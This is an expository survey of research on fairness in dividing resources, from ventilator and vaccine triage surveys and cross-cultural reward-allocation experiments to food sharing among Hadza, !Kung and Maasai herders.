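Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in Europe and North America in August 2023 which of two patients should get the only ventilator, when either would almost certainly die without it. A patient with an 80 per cent chance of survival was 30 percentage points more likely to get it than one with a 20 per cent chance. A 75-year-old was 28 points less likely to get it than a 25-year-old. Having children added 9 points, being vaccinated 8 and volunteering 4, while disability made no reliable difference.

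The public therefore prefers to give vaccines to older people first and ventilators to younger people first. These preferences are consistent if people think that old age brings a danger that a vaccine can reduce, and that saving an older person on a ventilator gains fewer years of life.

The same respondents rated the fairness of eight procedures from 1 to 6. Treating patients with the best chance of survival first scored 5.0, youngest first 4.4, sickest first 4.2, the queue 3.3 and a lottery 2.4. Many people approved of both sickest first and best chance of survival first, the principle that most often conflicts with sickest first. Their choices between pairs of patients couldn't show which principle they would give up, because both patients in every pair faced death without treatment and were in that sense equally sick.

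Awad, Bago and colleagues (2022) found much less agreement in *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*. They surveyed representative samples of 1,000 people in each of Brazil, France, Japan and the United States, and 7,599 volunteers in 20 countries. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, five grounds for choosing who gets a ventilator: prognosis, age, later quality of life, and past or future work as a health worker. They also rated a queue and a lottery. Awad's team counted a person as accepting a ground only if they rated it above both the queue and the lottery.

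In the four representative samples, between 23 and 35 per cent accepted none of the five grounds, and between 12 and 23 per cent accepted all of them. These were the two largest groups in each country, and the volunteers divided the same way in all 20 countries. Prognosis was the least contested ground. Priority for health workers had little support, although participants in the vaccine experiment tended to favour them.

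The scoring probably exaggerates the split. Someone who gives both prognosis and the queue 70 points counts as rejecting prognosis, and French and Japanese respondents who rejected it still rated it above 50 on average. But the survey let people object to any selection among patients, whereas Duch's experiment made them select. *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, a choice experiment on vaccines and intensive care, describes forcing a choice as an advantage because it keeps egalitarian values out of the answers. Forcing a choice does help measure how people trade one attribute against another, but it can't show how many would rather not trade at all.

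### A lottery among nurses

*Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) tested support for equal chances in the same survey project as the vaccine experiment, with Russia added to the countries surveyed. All 15,380 respondents read about a clinic with 500 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half read that a lottery would choose the nurses, and the other half read that independent doctors would choose those who would benefit most. Respondents rated how appropriate their method was from 0 to 100, without hearing about the other method.

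The average was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors. The table shows six of the 14 countries.

| Country | Doctors decide | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| India | 70 | 62 |
| China | 69 | 61 |
| United States | 64 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 66 | 34 |
| France | 54 | 22 |
| Chile | 51 | 21 |

Ratings of the lottery varied by 41 points between countries, while ratings of the doctors varied by only 19. India and China were also among the three countries that accepted the most inequality from luck in the 60-country experiment on pay. Attitudes to luck may carry over from money to medicine, but two countries are weak evidence, and people there rated both the lottery and the doctors highly.

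Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the description of the doctors was flattering, because it implied that the doctors could tell which 500 nurses would benefit most. If the nurses were all equally at risk, a committee would have no basis for choosing among them, and ethicists recommend lotteries in that situation.

### The public, doctors and official rules

*How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) compared the views of lay people and general practitioners in Switzerland, using an online survey of 1,267 people from 2013 and 2014. Among lay people, 84 per cent thought it fair to give donor kidneys to the sickest first and 70 per cent thought it fair to use a waiting list, although Persad and colleagues reject both principles. The doctors most often rated allocation by prognosis as fair (80 per cent), followed by sickest first (75 per cent),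 and were divided over the waiting list. Doctors see what happens to very sick patients after a transplant, which may explain why they care more about prognosis.

Swiss law is closer to the lay view on organs. Patients whose lives are in immediate danger come first, then those who would benefit most, and waiting time is used only to break ties. According to Persad and colleagues, the US organ-sharing network in 2009 allocated kidneys mainly by waiting time and hearts mainly by urgency. Both countries' rules relied on principles that these ethicists consider unjustified.

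Italian guidelines for intensive care in the pandemic took the opposite approach. *Among equity and dignity*, a review of European guidelines, reports that the Italian society of intensive care doctors let clinicians judge a patient unsuitable for intensive treatment for the sake of the greatest common benefit. Estonian guidelines also shifted the focus from the patient to the community. The public's choices between ventilator patients were closer to these guidelines than to the Swiss organ rules.

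Vaccine plans differed more between countries than public opinion did. The British plan put care workers first and then went mainly by age, until everyone over 50 or with a health condition had been offered a dose. British respondents, like those elsewhere, would also have given priority to teachers, police officers and factory workers. French experts recommended giving priority to workers in contact with the public, such as shop and transport staff. Respondents in most countries wanted priority for people on low incomes, but Duch and colleagues knew of no government that explicitly gave it.

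### Is there more agreement than about income?

The vaccine and pay studies measure agreement differently, so the vaccine results don't necessarily show stronger agreement, even though they appear to. Duch and colleagues found that average preferences about vaccines point the same way in every country. The same is true of pay, since people in every country surveyed wanted smaller gaps. The 60-country experiment instead estimated how many people hold each view, and those numbers differed greatly between countries. When Awad and colleagues counted people in a similar way, they found deep divisions over ventilators too.

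Part of the agreement on vaccines comes from the study's design. Duch's team took the five attributes from government plans, so respondents couldn't disagree about a queue, a lottery or a patient's past behaviour. *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries* (Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) included other attributes. Its respondents still favoured health workers and people with medical conditions, but they also favoured citizens over non-citizens and people who had signed up early, which few experts would defend. Online panels might also attract people with similar views, but that can't fully explain the agreement, because the same respondents disagreed sharply about compulsory vaccination. Of these, 38 per cent were strongly in favour and 24 per cent were strongly opposed.

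The emergency best explains the large advantage of key workers. The experiment stated each person's risks separately, so a job as a teacher or factory worker revealed little more about how badly that person needed a vaccine. But vaccinating such workers helps to reopen schools and keep shops supplied, so respondents stood to gain. Duch and colleagues say they can't easily separate altruism from the wish to avoid infection or to end the pandemic.

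A shared view of health better explains why people everywhere give weight to the risk of death. Researchers compare illnesses using disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* reports weights for 82 conditions, based on judgements by representative samples in four European countries. The weights ranged from 0.005 for mild anaemia to 0.761 for admission to intensive care, and correlated highly with those from earlier studies. People can therefore agree closely on how bad a condition is, though they rarely agree on how much work a salary deserves.

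People can agree on how bad a condition is without agreeing on whose recovery is worth more. Economists often measure treatments in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health, and assume that each such year has the same value for everyone. De Silva, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value*, note evidence that people value health gains for children more highly, and interviewed 41 Australians to find out why. Nationality can also affect who people think should be treated first. In April 2021, according to *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, 67 per cent of Americans wanted enough vaccine for people in their own country even if people in developing countries had to wait longer.

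Vaccine studies also leave out whether people are responsible for their position, the question that causes the most disagreement about income. People disagree again when patients may have contributed to their illness. Krütli's respondents were divided over whether risky behaviour should lower a patient's priority for a kidney, and those further to the political right were more likely to think it should. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares language models' choices with those in a human study, where most people gave the kidney to the patient whose habits had not harmed their health.

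### Answers that change with the question

People's answers about medicine also depend on how researchers ask. Buckwalter and Peterson (2020), in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that Americans rated every principle lower when resources were scarce. Treating people in queue order lost the most support and priority for the seriously ill lost the least, so the ranking of principles depended partly on how bad the shortage was. Under scarcity, Americans rated priority for the seriously ill highest, whereas Keßler and Krumpal's respondents put the chance of survival first.

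In Keßler and Krumpal's experiment, patients who were already on a ventilator had no advantage over those who weren't. But Awad and colleagues found that people rated every reason for choosing a patient lower when it meant moving a ventilator from one patient to another. Someone comparing eight attributes may barely notice that one of them involves ending a person's treatment. Ending treatment without the patient's consent is unlawful in some European countries.

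Studies of sharing vaccines between countries found a similar conflict. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* describes two experiments that included Germans. In one, which stated the cost to German households, people choosing between international agreements preferred those that included only EU states, cost less and covered more of their own population. In the other, they gave priority to countries with more deaths and fewer intensive care beds, even when they imagined that they or a vulnerable relative were still waiting for a dose.

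Many studies force respondents to choose between patients, so people who can't decide are also recorded as preferring one. In a study of Dutch students that Thomas and colleagues describe, most said that two dying patients equally deserved the only hospital bed, but just 17 per cent let a coin decide. The rest picked one patient. When Keßler and Krumpal added the option of leaving the choice to chance, respondents used it in 20 per cent of pairs, and 62 per cent used it at least once, even though a lottery had the lowest fairness rating of all.

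In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues compared people with language models on an earlier set of 14 kidney decisions, in which patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. People chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, far more often than the models did. Earlier work has also found that individuals' answers to such choices are unstable. An average preference can therefore be much steadier than any one person's judgement, and a hospital that adopted the average would still have to explain it to patients who disagree.

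## How relationships and group membership change the rule

Most people in the studies so far divided things between strangers. A manager may pay her staff by results, split a restaurant bill equally with friends, and spend the most money on whichever child is ill, without feeling she has changed her mind about fairness.

Deutsch explained such shifts by the group's goals. As Morris and Leung summarise his hypothesis, people use equity when they want productivity, equality when they want harmony, and need when they want to protect each member's welfare. An employer who wants more units next week has a reason to pay A 8 dollars and B 4. If A and B are friends who want to stay friends, they have a reason to take 6 dollars each, since an unequal split could suggest that one of them is worth twice as much as the other. If they are brother and sister, B's medicine probably comes first. People in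 two countries could therefore divide the same money differently because they have different goals, even if they agree about which rule suits which goal.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed a similar theory in the early 1990s, but based it on kinds of relationship instead of goals. In communal sharing, members of a group take what they need from a common stock. In equality matching, people keep things even, for example by taking turns. In market pricing, they use ratios, such as pay per unit. In authority ranking, which has no equivalent among Deutsch's three rules, people of higher rank get more or choose first. Fiske thought people everywhere know all four and that cultures differ in where they apply them. The two theories can make different predictions. If two friends start a business to make money, Deutsch's hypothesis suggests they will divide the profits by contribution, while Fiske's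 suggests they may go on dividing things evenly as friends do.

### Chinese and American students

The psychologists Kwok Leung and Michael Bond tested whether culture affects how people divide rewards. They first had to know whether Chinese and American students judge contributions alike. In *How Chinese and Americans Reward Task-Related Contributions*, they described a student who had either helped or hindered a group's class project. The Chinese students' ratings of that student's contribution were close to the Americans'. If Chinese and American students then divide rewards differently, the reason is probably not that they disagree about who did the work.

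In a 1984 study, Leung and Bond compared how Chinese and Americans divided a reward with a member of their in-group (people they count as their own) or of an out-group (everyone else). With out-group members, the Chinese generally followed equity, dividing in proportion to contribution, as the Americans did. With in-group members, the Chinese divided equally if they had contributed a lot and followed equity if they had contributed little.

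The Chinese participants consistently chose the rule that gave more to the other person when that person belonged to their in-group. A made 8 of the 12 units and B made 4. If A divides the 12 dollars equally, A keeps 6 dollars instead of 8. If B divides them by contribution, B keeps 4 dollars instead of 6. A researcher who tested only people in A's position would therefore conclude that the Chinese prefer equality, while testing only people in B's position would lead to the conclusion that they prefer equity.

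Hui, Triandis and Yee (1991) separately measured egalitarianism, which moves shares from proportional towards equal, and generosity, which moves them in the partner's favour. If A splits the money 6–6, the division is both egalitarian and generous. If B keeps only 3 dollars, the division is generous but even less equal than a proportional split. Chinese and American participants divided an imaginary reward between themselves and either a friend or a colleague, from a fund that was either limited or unlimited. The Chinese participants were more generous than the Americans, especially towards friends. They were also more egalitarian when the fund was unlimited and they could pay their partner more without taking less themselves.

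Hui and colleagues also measured how collectivist each participant was. When they adjusted for these scores, the difference between the Chinese and Americans in egalitarianism shrank, but the difference in generosity did not. Collectivism, at least as the questionnaire measured it, therefore explains only part of the gap. It does not explain the generosity that would account for Leung and Bond's results.

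Generosity can also affect how people share credit when nobody knows exactly who did what. In *Cultural construction of success and epistemic motives moderate American-Chinese differences*, Leung, Kim and colleagues describe a tendency in such cases for Americans to give themselves more credit than they deserve, and for the Chinese to give their group more than it deserves. But in their own experiment, they found this difference only under certain conditions.

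### Collectivists who preferred equity

Gerardo Marín found in 1985 that Indonesians and Americans both preferred equity to equality, whether the people involved were strangers, friends or relatives. If collectivism favours equality within the group, the Indonesians should have behaved like the Chinese. But according to Silva and Caetano (2016), in *Organizational Justice Across Cultures*, Marín's students imagined receiving a reward and judged the person who divided it. Unlike Leung and Bond's participants, they couldn't show generosity by taking less, so the results may differ because of the task rather than the country.

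Comparisons of Japan, South Korea and the United States have given conflicting results. Morris and Leung report that Leung and Saburo Iwawaki found no difference between the three countries in 1988. Two years later, Kim, Park and Suzuki found that Koreans followed equality more closely than Japanese and Americans, who did not differ from each other. Silva and Caetano suggest that this is because Japan and the United States score high on another of Hofstede's scales, masculinity, which measures how much a culture values achievement, so Japan's emphasis on achievement might offset its collectivism. But with only three countries and two scales, it is easy to find such an explanation for almost any result, and this one doesn't explain why the 1988 study found no difference.

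Mexico is also a collectivist country. In *Distributive justice in Northern Mexico and the US*, Fadil, Segrest‐Purkiss and colleagues (2004) had Northern Mexicans and Americans divide money in 16 imaginary situations, some involving in-groups and some out-groups. The Mexicans' and Americans' choices differed reliably in only one situation, about what chance would produce in 16 comparisons. Fadil and colleagues conclude that the two cultures have converged in the border region, where many Mexicans work in factories that export to the United States. That may be true, but without earlier answers from the same region we can't tell whether Mexicans and Americans there ever differed.

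Leung responded to these failures in 1997 with a theory that returns to Deutsch's goals. In this theory, a situation suggests a goal, the goal suggests a rule, and culture affects which goal people have in mind in a given situation. A workplace may make both Americans and Chinese think about productivity, while a shared meal makes only one group think about harmony. Morris and Leung use the theory to explain why mainland Chinese participants in a 1995 study by Chao Chen followed equity when dividing rewards in a company. They also use it to explain Indians' greater attention to need, which Leung attributed to scarcity.

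The theory fits the results reasonably well, but researchers mostly inferred people's goals from how they divided the money. They took an equal split as evidence that people wanted harmony, then used that wish to explain the split. Morris and Leung say the theory still needs direct tests. A good test would ask people about their goals, or give them a goal, before they divide anything.

In *Situational determinants of reward allocation*, Fisek and Hysom (2011) asked people what division would be fair in imaginary groups that differed in size, task, and how much their members differed in status. They argue that people give each rule a weight rather than switching from one to another, and that equity gets more weight when the situation makes productivity, status and competence more relevant. On this view, a compromise such as 7 dollars for A and 5 for B is a normal answer, and classifying it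 as either equity or equality loses information.

### Two meta-analyses

Researchers have twice pooled studies from many countries to test whether individualism predicts which rule people prefer. Sama and Papamarcos (2000), in *Hofstede's I-C Dimension as Predictive of Allocative Behaviors*, found that people in individualist countries favoured equity, while people in collectivist countries favoured equality or need. In collectivist countries, people also seemed to prefer equity with out-group members and equality or need with in-group members, which resembles Leung and Bond's finding.

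Silva and Caetano report, however, that a 2003 meta-analysis by Ronald Fischer and Peter Smith compared equity and equality in 14 countries and found that collectivism did not significantly predict which one people preferred, but hierarchy did. People in countries with larger differences of rank preferred equity more strongly and thought better of those who used it.

Collectivist countries tend to be more hierarchical, which may reconcile the two findings. If collectivism favours equality and hierarchy favours equity, as Silva and Caetano suggest, the two influences could cancel out. A study that looks only at collectivism would give different answers depending on how hierarchical its collectivist countries were. But the two traits are hard to separate with only 14 countries, so Fischer and Smith's result is better evidence that collectivism alone doesn't explain the differences than that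 hierarchy causes them. Schäfer et al. (2015) cite the same meta-analysis as evidence that people in many societies prefer rewards that reflect how much work each person did.

The studies available to pool are also rather narrow. Silva and Caetano reviewed 60 empirical studies of justice in organisations, which cover decision procedures as well as rewards. The United States appears in 73 per cent of them and sub-Saharan Africa in 3 per cent. Nearly half compare only two countries, which will differ in wealth, schooling and labour law as well as in collectivism. Only 19 per cent measured culture, and most of the others used nationality as a proxy for values.

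Studies that measured cultural values have had mixed results. Hundley and Sánchez Runde (2008), in *Cross-national differences in the determination of pay fairness judgments*, asked people in several countries to judge the fairness of pay for employees who differed in performance, seniority, schooling and need. Countries gave these factors different weights, but neither the usual classification of countries nor people's own scores for collectivism explained the differences well. Adamovic (2022), in *The cultural influence on employees' preferences for reward allocation rules*, surveyed 3,432 employees in 28 countries and found that employees' own cultural values were related to the rule they preferred. Employees thought supervisors fair if they rewarded performance, but also if they divided rewards equally or rewarded help beyond the job description.

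How a firm divides rewards may depend less on its country than on what kind of organisation it is. *How Do Organizations Allocate Rewards?* (Fischer, Smith and colleagues, 2007) compared the rules that employers in six nations, including Germany, Brazil and the United States, reportedly used. Only characteristics of the organisations predicted how much they relied on equality. Reliance on equity depended on both the organisation and how highly the country valued ambition and success. Allocation by need was more common where unemployment was high and people valued ties to the group. Ronald Fischer's *Organizational reward allocation* (2004), an earlier comparison of British and German employers, found large differences between the private and public sectors. It also found that both equity and need mattered more in Britain than in Germany, which a single scale from equity to equality can't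 represent.

### What people count as a contribution

Even people who agree on equity may disagree about what counts as a contribution. According to Silva and Caetano, people in societies that are both collectivist and hierarchical tend to count long service, social skills and personal connections, while people in more individualist and egalitarian societies may count only performance and efficiency.

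Suppose A made 8 units and has worked at the firm for 10 years, while B made 4 units and has worked there for 20. A contributed two thirds of the output and one third of the years of service. An employer who gives output and service equal weight will split 12 dollars evenly between them. This division is proportional to their contributions, but someone who knew only about the units would think the employer was following an equality rule.

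*Equity or equality?* (2005) argues that the equal shares seen in collectivist cultures are a form of equity, not a separate rule. This would explain why the same people can seem to prefer equality in one study and equity in another. But almost any division can be called equitable if we decide afterwards what counts as a contribution. To test the argument, researchers have to find out what people count as a contribution before seeing how they divide the money, or use a task in which only one kind of contribution is possible.

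### Partners in Los Angeles and Osaka

Konow and colleagues studied 432 students, half from Los Angeles and half from Osaka. Students had six minutes to prepare letters for mailing, and each letter earned 1 dollar or 150 yen. The researchers then grouped productive students with unproductive ones, so that an equitable division would differ clearly from an equal one, and had someone divide the joint earnings.

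The person dividing the money was a spectator, an anonymous partner or an acquainted partner. Spectators divided the earnings of two strangers for a fixed fee. Anonymous partners divided earnings between themselves and someone they had not met. Acquainted partners first met face to face in pairs. Half of the pairs spent up to five minutes agreeing how to share money with another pair, and the other half only learned how much that pair had left them. One partner then divided the pair's money between the two of them.

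To find out how much the letters mattered, Konow and colleagues fitted this equation in each case:

share of the money = a + b × share of the letters

Under pure equality, a is 0.5 and b is 0, so the number of letters makes no difference. Under pure equity, a is 0 and b is 1. The table shows the estimates of b in each country, and the percentage of all decisions closest to each kind of division.

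| Who divided | b, United States | b, Japan | Proportional | Equal | Took everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator | 1.06 | 0.88 | 81% | 19% | – |
| Anonymous partner | 0.75 | 0.66 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Acquainted partner | 0.44 | 0.49 | 45% | 49% | 6% |

Spectators in both countries followed equity, even in Japan, where the usual theory predicts equality. Partners in both countries gave the letters less weight, and partners who had met gave them the least. Konow and colleagues conclude that equity is the rule for impersonal decisions, and that people move towards equality as the relationship becomes more personal.

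The evidence for this is weaker for anonymous partners than for acquainted ones. If A prepared 8 letters and B prepared 4, the combined estimates for both countries give these divisions of the 12 dollars.

| Who divides | A's share if A is the divider or a spectator decides | B's share if B is the divider or a spectator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Spectator | $7.80 | $3.96 |
| Anonymous partner | $8.24 | $5.56 |
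| Acquainted partner | $7.36 | $5.48 |

Among anonymous partners, A keeps slightly more than the 8 dollars he or she earned, while B, who earned 4, keeps much more than that. Self-interest could also produce this pattern, if productive students appealed to equity and unproductive ones to equality because those rules paid them better. Among acquainted partners, A keeps 64 cents less than he or she earned, which self-interest doesn't explain unless A was embarrassed or expected to run into B on campus. B still gains more from the move towards equality than A gives up.

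Unlike the anonymous partners, the acquainted ones knew each other's faces and had talked. About half of the dividers had also just decided with their partner how to share money with another pair, so we can't tell which of these differences brought their divisions closer to equality.

The amount of money also mattered. Acquainted partners with very little to divide ignored the letters and split it evenly, while those with an average amount had a b of about 0.53 and those with more came closer still to proportional shares. Friends do something similar when they split a small restaurant bill evenly but keep careful accounts for a shared house. But the amounts depended on how much one pair had already kept from the other rather than on chance, so the people with the most to divide were often those who had given away the least.

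The decision between pairs was meant to test loyalty to an in-group. Neither pair knew who had prepared how many letters. If collectivists favour their own group, Japanese pairs should have kept more than half of the four people's earnings, and American pairs about half. Instead, American pairs kept 64 per cent and Japanese pairs 54 per cent. However, a partner met a few minutes earlier may be a poor substitute for a relative or an old colleague. Fischer and Derham (2016) pooled data from 21,266 people in 18 societies and found that in cultures that give individuals little autonomy, people favour their own side more when the groups are real than when a researcher has just created them.

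Konow and colleagues also gave the students a 32-item questionnaire on individualism and collectivism. The scores did not predict how the students divided the money. American students scored higher than Japanese students on both collectivism scales, which suggests that the questionnaire does not measure what separates the two countries.

### Why two countries agreed and 60 did not

In the published version of the study, Konow and colleagues conclude that people largely agree about these rules when well informed, and that countries differ more in how willing people are to act on them. The 60-country experiment, which also used spectators, found that people in different countries disagree a good deal about which inequalities are fair.

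Most of that disagreement was about luck, which Konow's spectators never had to judge. All the differences in earnings came from preparing letters, and 79 per cent of the students agreed that their performance depended on things they could control. The two experiments' results are much closer where earnings came from performance. In Konow's experiment, 19 per cent of spectators came closest to an equal split, and in the 60 countries, the researchers classed 27 per cent of people as egalitarians.

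The samples were also very different. Konow and colleagues studied students in two rich countries, with only 24 spectators in each. The gap of 0.18 between the American and Japanese estimates of b has a standard error of about 0.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment also could not reliably detect a true gap of up to 0.5. The study is good evidence that Japanese students do not simply divide equally, but much weaker evidence that Japanese and American ideas of fairness are the same.

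The importance of country relative to situation therefore depends on where the money came from. When people had worked for the money, moving from spectator to acquainted partner lowered b by 0.62 in the United States and by 0.39 in Japan, while b never differed by more than 0.18 between the two countries for people in the same position. When the money came from a lottery, spectators in Norway and China chose very different divisions in identical situations.

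## Sharing on demand among foragers

Foragers mostly divide food among people they have known for years and will go on living with, unlike the partners in Los Angeles and Osaka, who had known each other for a few minutes. The division often begins when someone asks for a share. Anthropologists call it demand sharing when people hand over food or goods because someone asks and refusing is hard. Drawing on Aboriginal Australia, Peterson (1993) argued in *Demand Sharing* that foragers admire generosity, but that much of their sharing is a response to demands rather than unprompted.

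### Dividing a large kill

*Hunter-Gatherer Societies Are Often Put On a Pedestal As Paragons of Equality* (allAfrica, 2026), by the anthropologists Duncan Stibbard Hawkes and Christopher von Rueden, describes how the Hadza of Tanzania share a kudu, a large antelope. Unable to carry the carcass home alone, the hunter covers it in dry grass to hide it from hyenas and goes back to camp for help. People rush to the kill, cut it up, carry it back and divide it again. Every family gets some meat, and they share more of it after cooking. People from other camps may also come and expect a share. On a good day the hunter's family keeps half, but sometimes much less.

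In *Better to Receive Than to Give*, Frank Marlowe reports that the Hadza have no formal rules about who gets how much, except that only grown men should eat a few parts, such as the heart and liver. Each household ends up with a roughly equal share, so a couple would get about as much as a family of six, though sharing after cooking may even this out.

Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung, or Ju/'hoansi, of the Kalahari in the 1960s, found that meat from a hunt belongs to whoever owns the first arrow to hit the animal properly. Men often hunt with borrowed arrows, so the owner may be someone who stayed in camp. Owning the meat mainly means having to distribute it, and taking the blame if people are unhappy with their portions.

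Hadza hunters seem to have little say over who eats their meat. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza from the late 1950s, argued that their sharing is not a form of exchange. A hunter who doesn't choose who gets his meat can't use it to put anyone in his debt.

Asking for something doesn't reliably show need. Peterson thought that people also make demands to test a relationship or to get others to recognise their rights. Someone who isn't hungry may still ask for meat to avoid losing their claim to it.

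Refusing to share can have social consequences. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier ethnography on how people publicly denounce those who are stingy and keep asking them for food. They may shun someone who persists and, rarely, drive that person out. When Marlowe asked the Hadza what they do about a stingy campmate, the most common answer was that they move away.

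People can avoid these demands by hiding food. Men who find honey sometimes sneak it into their own households, and women share more of what they gather within the household or with close kin. An animal as large as a kudu can't be hidden, so Hadza families may share large game widely because everyone can see it, as well as because there is a lot of it.

### Equality that nobody has to prefer

Anthropologists use "levelling" to mean the ways people bring down anyone who tries to gain more power, status or property than the rest. Ridicule is a common method. When Lee bought a huge ox for a Christmas feast, his !Kung neighbours told him for days that it was a bag of bones. They talk about a good hunter's kill in the same way. One man explained to Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, so "we cool his heart and make him gentle".

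The Hadza can escape a bully without confrontation by leaving. They move camp four to ten times a year and often switch camps, so a bully soon has nobody left to boss about. Moving so often also limits their property to what they can carry.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers still want to dominate others, but when someone tries, the others join forces to ridicule, ignore, disobey or replace him. Suppose each of five people would most like to lead and would least like to be led. Anyone who tries to take charge faces four opponents, so nobody leads, even though each would rather lead than be equal. The same reasoning applies to someone who tries to keep a whole carcass.

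Thomson and colleagues looked for levelling practices in 666 passages of ethnography on four African forager groups with no recent common ancestry. Three of the groups have what Woodburn called immediate-return economies, in which people eat food soon after they get it and store little. In all three, people formed coalitions to suppress anyone who acted as a superior. The fourth group, which has more of a delayed-return economy, with stored food and stronger property rights, used fewer levelling practices.

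That pattern fits Woodburn's theory, but it comes from a small sample, and the researchers chose African foragers because earlier writers had called them the most egalitarian. In the worldwide search they tried first, the first 400 paragraphs more often described some kind of hierarchy. Levelling is therefore a good explanation of how some foragers stay equal, but it isn't evidence that foragers in general do.

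### Why hunters give up the meat

The table lists five explanations of why a hunter lets other people eat what he has killed, with an observation that would support each.

| Explanation | The hunter's reason | Supporting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | He will often come home with nothing | People share unpredictable foods more widely than reliable ones |
| Reciprocity | The people he feeds will feed him later | Those who give more get more back |
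| Tolerated theft | Surplus meat isn't worth fighting over | The size of the surplus determines how much he gives up, whoever is asking |
| Costly signalling | A difficult kill earns him status | Men chase large game when small game would feed their families better |
| Levelling | The others would turn on him if he kept it | People act against hoarders even when they have no claim to the food |

Sharing insures hunters against days without a kill. Suppose each hunter kills a large animal on one day in 30. Alone, he has a fresh kill on about 3 per cent of days. If ten such hunters share, at least one makes a kill on about 29 per cent of days (1 − (29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.29). But a lazy hunter would benefit as much as a hard-working one, so this insurance needs some way to exclude freeloaders. Reciprocity can exclude them if people stop giving to those who never give back.

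Tolerated theft works without memory of past gifts. Suppose successive portions of meat are worth 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 to whoever eats them that day. The hunter has six portions and a hungry neighbour has none. The hunter's sixth portion is worth nothing to him and 10 to the neighbour, so the neighbour will try harder to get it. The same is true of the fifth, worth 2 to the hunter and 8 to the neighbour, and the fourth, worth 4 to the hunter and 6 to the neighbour. The third is worth 6 to the hunter and 4 to the neighbour, so the hunter defends it. They end up with three portions each, and an observer might easily mistake this for a rule of equal shares.

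Records of who ate what support conflicting conclusions, even for a single people. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (2001), in *Hunting and Nuclear Families*, found that little of the meat from large Hadza kills went to the hunter's own household, and that men who hunted more, or more successfully, got no more meat from other men's kills. This counts strongly against reciprocity. *Hadza meat sharing* (2001), by the same researchers, concludes that the data don't fit the idea that hunters swap shares to reduce risk.

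Researchers who followed 75 Hadza hunting trips in 1985–1988 suspect that hunters want a reputation as good neighbours. The men rarely pursued small game and never spent more than about five minutes on it, although taking it would have increased their families' income. Costly signalling theory predicts this pattern.

*Household and kin provisioning by Hadza men*, by Brian Wood and Marlowe, used data from 2005 to 2009 and found that a hunter's household got significantly more than others from his large kills. Men also directed food to their wives, children and relatives in other households. Married men with children at home brought food to camp on 42 per cent of days, compared with 28 per cent for single men. Hadza practice may have changed in the 20 years since the earlier study, or the camps may have differed. Either way, a hunter in the later study had more reason to hunt for his family.

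Elsewhere the evidence for reciprocity is better. Michael Gurven and others found in 2000 that Aché who produced and shared more than average received more food, from more people, when they were ill or injured. A hunter who never gets back as much meat as he gives may still benefit, because a meal is worth more to him when he can't hunt. In 2013 Adrian Jaeggi and Gurven combined studies of 32 populations of humans and other primates. They found a correlation between giving and receiving of 0.20 to 0.48, depending on how strictly they controlled for other explanations. Reciprocity mattered about as much as kinship or tolerated theft, so none of the three can fully explain sharing.

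The evidence is mixed on whether people share food as insurance against shortages. Cross-cultural comparisons by Carol Ember and colleagues and by Erik Ringen and colleagues found more sharing between households where food supplies are riskier. But Bird, Smith and Kushnick (2002) found a pattern that fits tolerated theft better when they studied fishing, shellfish collecting and turtle hunting among the Meriam of Australia's Torres Strait. The size of a harvest strongly predicted whether people shared it, while the risk of failure had only a weak effect.

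The anthropologist Bruce Winterhalder reviewed models of sharing and concluded that it has several causes, whose mix depends on circumstances. He also connected demand sharing with foragers' limiting how much they produce. A woman who knows her neighbours will ask for any extra tubers has less reason to dig them.

### Gifts that only need can justify

The Maasai of East Africa herd cattle rather than forage, but their custom of *osotua* (literally "umbilical cord") is a clear example of sharing based on need. Two people in an *osotua* relationship may ask each other for livestock only when they are in need, and must give when asked unless giving would threaten their own survival. Nobody keeps accounts of these gifts. The Maasai also have *esile*, or debt, which the borrower must repay.

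Suppose A and B each need 60 cattle to support their households. A drought leaves A with 45 and B with 90. Under osotua, A asks for 15, and B gives them and keeps 75. A owes nothing, but if thieves later reduce B's herd to 50, B can ask A for help. Under esile, A would owe B 15 cattle, and repaying them before A's herd had grown would leave A with 45 again.

Osotua raises A's herd to 60 and leaves the rest of the surplus with B, rather than making the herds equal. This is like the floor under incomes that students chose behind the veil of ignorance, except that B's own floor comes first. As Athena Aktipis describes the rules in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, people should ask only if they are in need and give if they are asked and able. People therefore cheat by asking without need or refusing a request they could meet, not by failing to repay as they would with a debt.

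Aktipis and the anthropologist Lee Cronk tested osotua, the custom of giving to those in need, in computer simulations of pairs of herders whose animals sometimes die in large numbers. Herds survived better with osotua than with no transfers or with equally frequent transfers that did not depend on need, so the timing of the gifts was what helped. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) then compared osotua with esile and found that osotua led to higher survival and more equal herds. The simulated herders always followed the rules, but real herders have to notice when someone asks without needing to. That may be easier when the person claims to lack cattle than when they claim to be hungry.

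Cronk also had Maasai play a trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. When he introduced it as an osotua game, players sent less and returned less. Although osotua is a custom of generosity, neither player was in need, so it gave them no reason to give much.

### Generous in camp, selfish in games

The Hadza, the best-known case of this mismatch, share food every day, yet their ultimatum offers were among the lowest in the small-scale societies studied. In the games Marlowe ran in 2002, dictators most often gave nothing, and ultimatum proposers most often offered 10 per cent, the offer that earned them the most on average.

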